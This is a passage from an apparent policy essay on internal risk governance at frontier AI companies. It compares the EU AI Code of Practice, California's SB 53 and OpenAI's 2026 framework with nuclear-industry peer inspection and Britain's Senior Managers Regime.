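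The profit argument seems right about very expensive refusals but too pessimistic about the rest. A risk officer may be able to secure a $1 million pause but not stop a $1 billion product. OpenAI did give up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was under public pressure and preparing to sell shares. Its leaders may have thought caution was good for business, and law can make that true more often.

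A reviewer who can tell an executive that a launch would break the law has a stronger argument than one who can cite only company policy. But rules depend on people inside the company to carry them out. The regulator may never hear about a problem unless the reviewer was able to find it and wrote it down.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly large-scale harms to health, safety, security or society. Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. One of the ten commitments in its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers how a company organises this work.

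Under Measure 8.1, signatories "clearly define responsibilities" at every level. The Code presumes that a company complies if it does the following:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks, and assign parts of them to the managers below.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. This person "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk.
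- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with the support of an internal audit function or an equivalent.

This is very close to the three lines model. Small and medium-sized companies get a simpler version, and larger companies may organise themselves differently if they can justify it. The third item is probably the most demanding for AI companies. An executive in charge of both research and safety, as Mia Glaese became at OpenAI in July 2026, could not fill that role, so OpenAI would need someone else in it.

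Measure 8.2 makes the board and top executives oversee whether these people get resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Listing computing power is good because companies can cut it without changing anyone's title. But "appropriate" is vague, and the measure would not have settled how much OpenAI owed its Superalignment team.

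In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of indicators of such a culture. These include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, staff who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and that lead to action, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a company that lacks one of them hasn't necessarily broken its promise.

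The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

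The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act but not the Code of Practice. Its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Code, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after releasing a model, they must also check whether they have followed the framework.

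### What California's SB 53 asks for

SB 53 is mandatory. Apart from its protections for employees who report problems, its main governance duty is a one-line requirement that a large developer's framework describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", meaning the processes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require a chief risk officer, a board committee or internal auditors.

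The company must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It also sends California's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alerts an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

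California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could save $40 million by skipping a test that its framework requires, and has a 10% chance of being caught. A $1 million fine would cost it $100,000 on average, so skipping the test would still save it money. A fine of 3% of revenue, the European maximum, would cost it $60 million on average, so running the test would be cheaper. Embarrassment and lawsuits add to the cost in both places, but California's penalty is too small to matter much by itself.

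SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises its chief risk officer will review every training run breaks the law if the officer misses one, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate oversight".

### OpenAI's answer to both laws

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

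The section on responsibility fits on one page. The table compares that section and relevant passages elsewhere in the document with the Code's provisions.

| The EU Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|
| Oversight by the board | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes |
| Executives who own the risks | Names two companies responsible for compliance, but no executives |
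| A separate executive who monitors risk | Mentions several senior posts, but gives none of them this role |
| Assurance for the board | Legal and compliance reviews; no mention of internal audit |
| Resources for risk work | No commitment on staff or computing power for safety assessment |
| Risk culture | No mention, although employees can escalate possible incidents |

OpenAI is more specific about changes to the framework. Its legal department runs the process, and the safety leaders, the chief compliance officer and certain other executives can propose changes. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI also promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if its yearly assessment finds that it has not followed the EU Code.

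For SB 53, this may well be enough, because the law requires little detail about governance. The EU Code requires much more but allows companies to publish only a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version that names the right executives. The oversight arrangement is harder to assess. The framework lists no decision that the Irish directors can block, and they may have little influence over a training run in the United States.

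### Who checks what companies write

A framework that a company writes about itself is useful only if somebody can check it. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for better policy later. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues argue that the state also needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Finding independent people to do the checking won't be easy. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

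California may soon go further. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while two rival bills would rely on independent organisations to verify companies' claims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates SAFE the strongest of the three but notes that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

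A monitor who works inside a company can check things that documents can't prove, such as whether engineers stop a run when the chief risk officer tells them to. But after a few years, the monitor may grow too close to the staff, as some second-line staff did at banks. A fixed term of two years would reduce that danger.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the operators in Pennsylvania had not learned from it. By the end of 1979, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants.

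About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant for around two weeks. The team includes engineers from other companies, who can tell whether staff follow the written procedures. INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5, and chief executives learn each other's ratings at a yearly meeting. An executive who might ignore an inspector's letter still has to face peers who know his plant was rated lowest.

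Companies also face financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. By law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every American reactor owner may have to pay about $160 million per reactor, so each company has a financial reason to worry about the worst plant in the country.

The industry's record improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one per reactor a year in the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, so better-run plants also earned more. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and training improved over the same years. Shutdowns and output are also weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster.

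One case suggests that INPO's peer pressure needed the regulator's backing to work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining still held the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government had caught the damage. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which helps staff speak openly but prevents the public from judging whether the inspections are any good.

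Most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies that could share their methods without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets. A similar program for AI companies could limit visits by rivals' engineers to monitoring, incident response and release records, and use permanent inspectors for anything that reveals how a model works. It would also need a substitute for the insurer, because no pool of insurers could easily cover a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

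### Personal accountability in British banks

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions or claiming ignorance. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. A bank gives its regulators a map of who is responsible for what, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts.

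When a bank breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager runs, the regulators can fine or ban the manager if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before the regime began. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

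Carlos Abarca was chief information officer at TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The move locked many people out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking it well enough. The regulator fined him £81,620 in 2023, after fining the bank £48.65 million. An AI executive who accepts a contractor's claim that a filter works, without asking for the test results, would be in much the same position.

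In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms that responded said the regime had improved people's behaviour. But firms may not want to give their regulator a negative answer, and there seems to be no good evidence that the regime has prevented bank failures. Regulators have fined very few people under it. The government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms, and critics say managers keep large files mainly to defend themselves.

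Even so, the regime would fill a gap in the EU Code and SB 53, which both let a company take the blame without any executive doing so. A regulator could start by requiring the list of risk owners, with each owner's signature and written powers. An executive asked to sign for a risk she can't control has a strong reason to demand the power to delay a release. Penalties should depend on what she knew and did, or she will have a reason to hide problems.

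### Voluntary promises and a planned standards body

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and reviews by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it had no means of enforcement, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

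In December the companies accepted the dates that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December they are to have an internal team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore keep every promise before anyone has audited anything, and a company that already has a safety team would not have to strengthen it.

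Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration.

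The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, certify outside auditors, and work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide testing with the government's testing centre. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep competitors out.

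The body does not seem to have launched by early December, and the companies have not explained how it would enforce its standards. Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But most brokers have to join FINRA by law, a government agency approves its rules, and it can fine or expel members. INPO had the support of a regulator and an insurer. A standards body that a company can leave when a rule becomes expensive would have no such support.

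It could still be useful before it has such powers. Its members could report near misses to it, let its inspectors choose which records to see, and share every member's results with all the chief executives. With so few members, even a company in the middle of the ranking would be noticed.

### Keeping legal duties from becoming paperwork

An inspector can check in minutes whether a document exists but may need weeks to find out whether a safeguard works, so companies put their effort into the documents. The retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within about three months, thieves had stolen the details of 40 million cards. Target's monitoring software had raised alerts, but staff did not act on them in time.

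Duplicate reports also take up scarce experts' time. Suppose the hypothetical company's eight risk staff each work 220 days a year, or 1,760 days in total. If five authorities each want a different report that takes 60 days, reporting uses 300 days, or 17% of the team's time. If all five accept one shared 60-day report plus a ten-day supplement for each, it uses 110 days. The 190 days saved are close to a full year's work for one person, who could be testing models instead. OpenAI's decision to answer two sets of rules in one document makes sense for this reason, provided the document doesn't cover only what the less demanding law requires.

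Fear of lawsuits can make documents less honest. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and a cautious lawyer might tell reviewers to discuss their doubts by phone. That would leave fewer written dissents, which make release decisions easier to check. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could go further and treat a recorded objection with a reasoned answer as evidence of care, and a suspiciously empty file as evidence against the company.

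Regulators can also ask companies for fewer documents and more demonstrations, such as stopping a training run or finding a planted fault while an inspector watches. Each year, they should list which required reports led them to act and stop requiring the ones nobody used.
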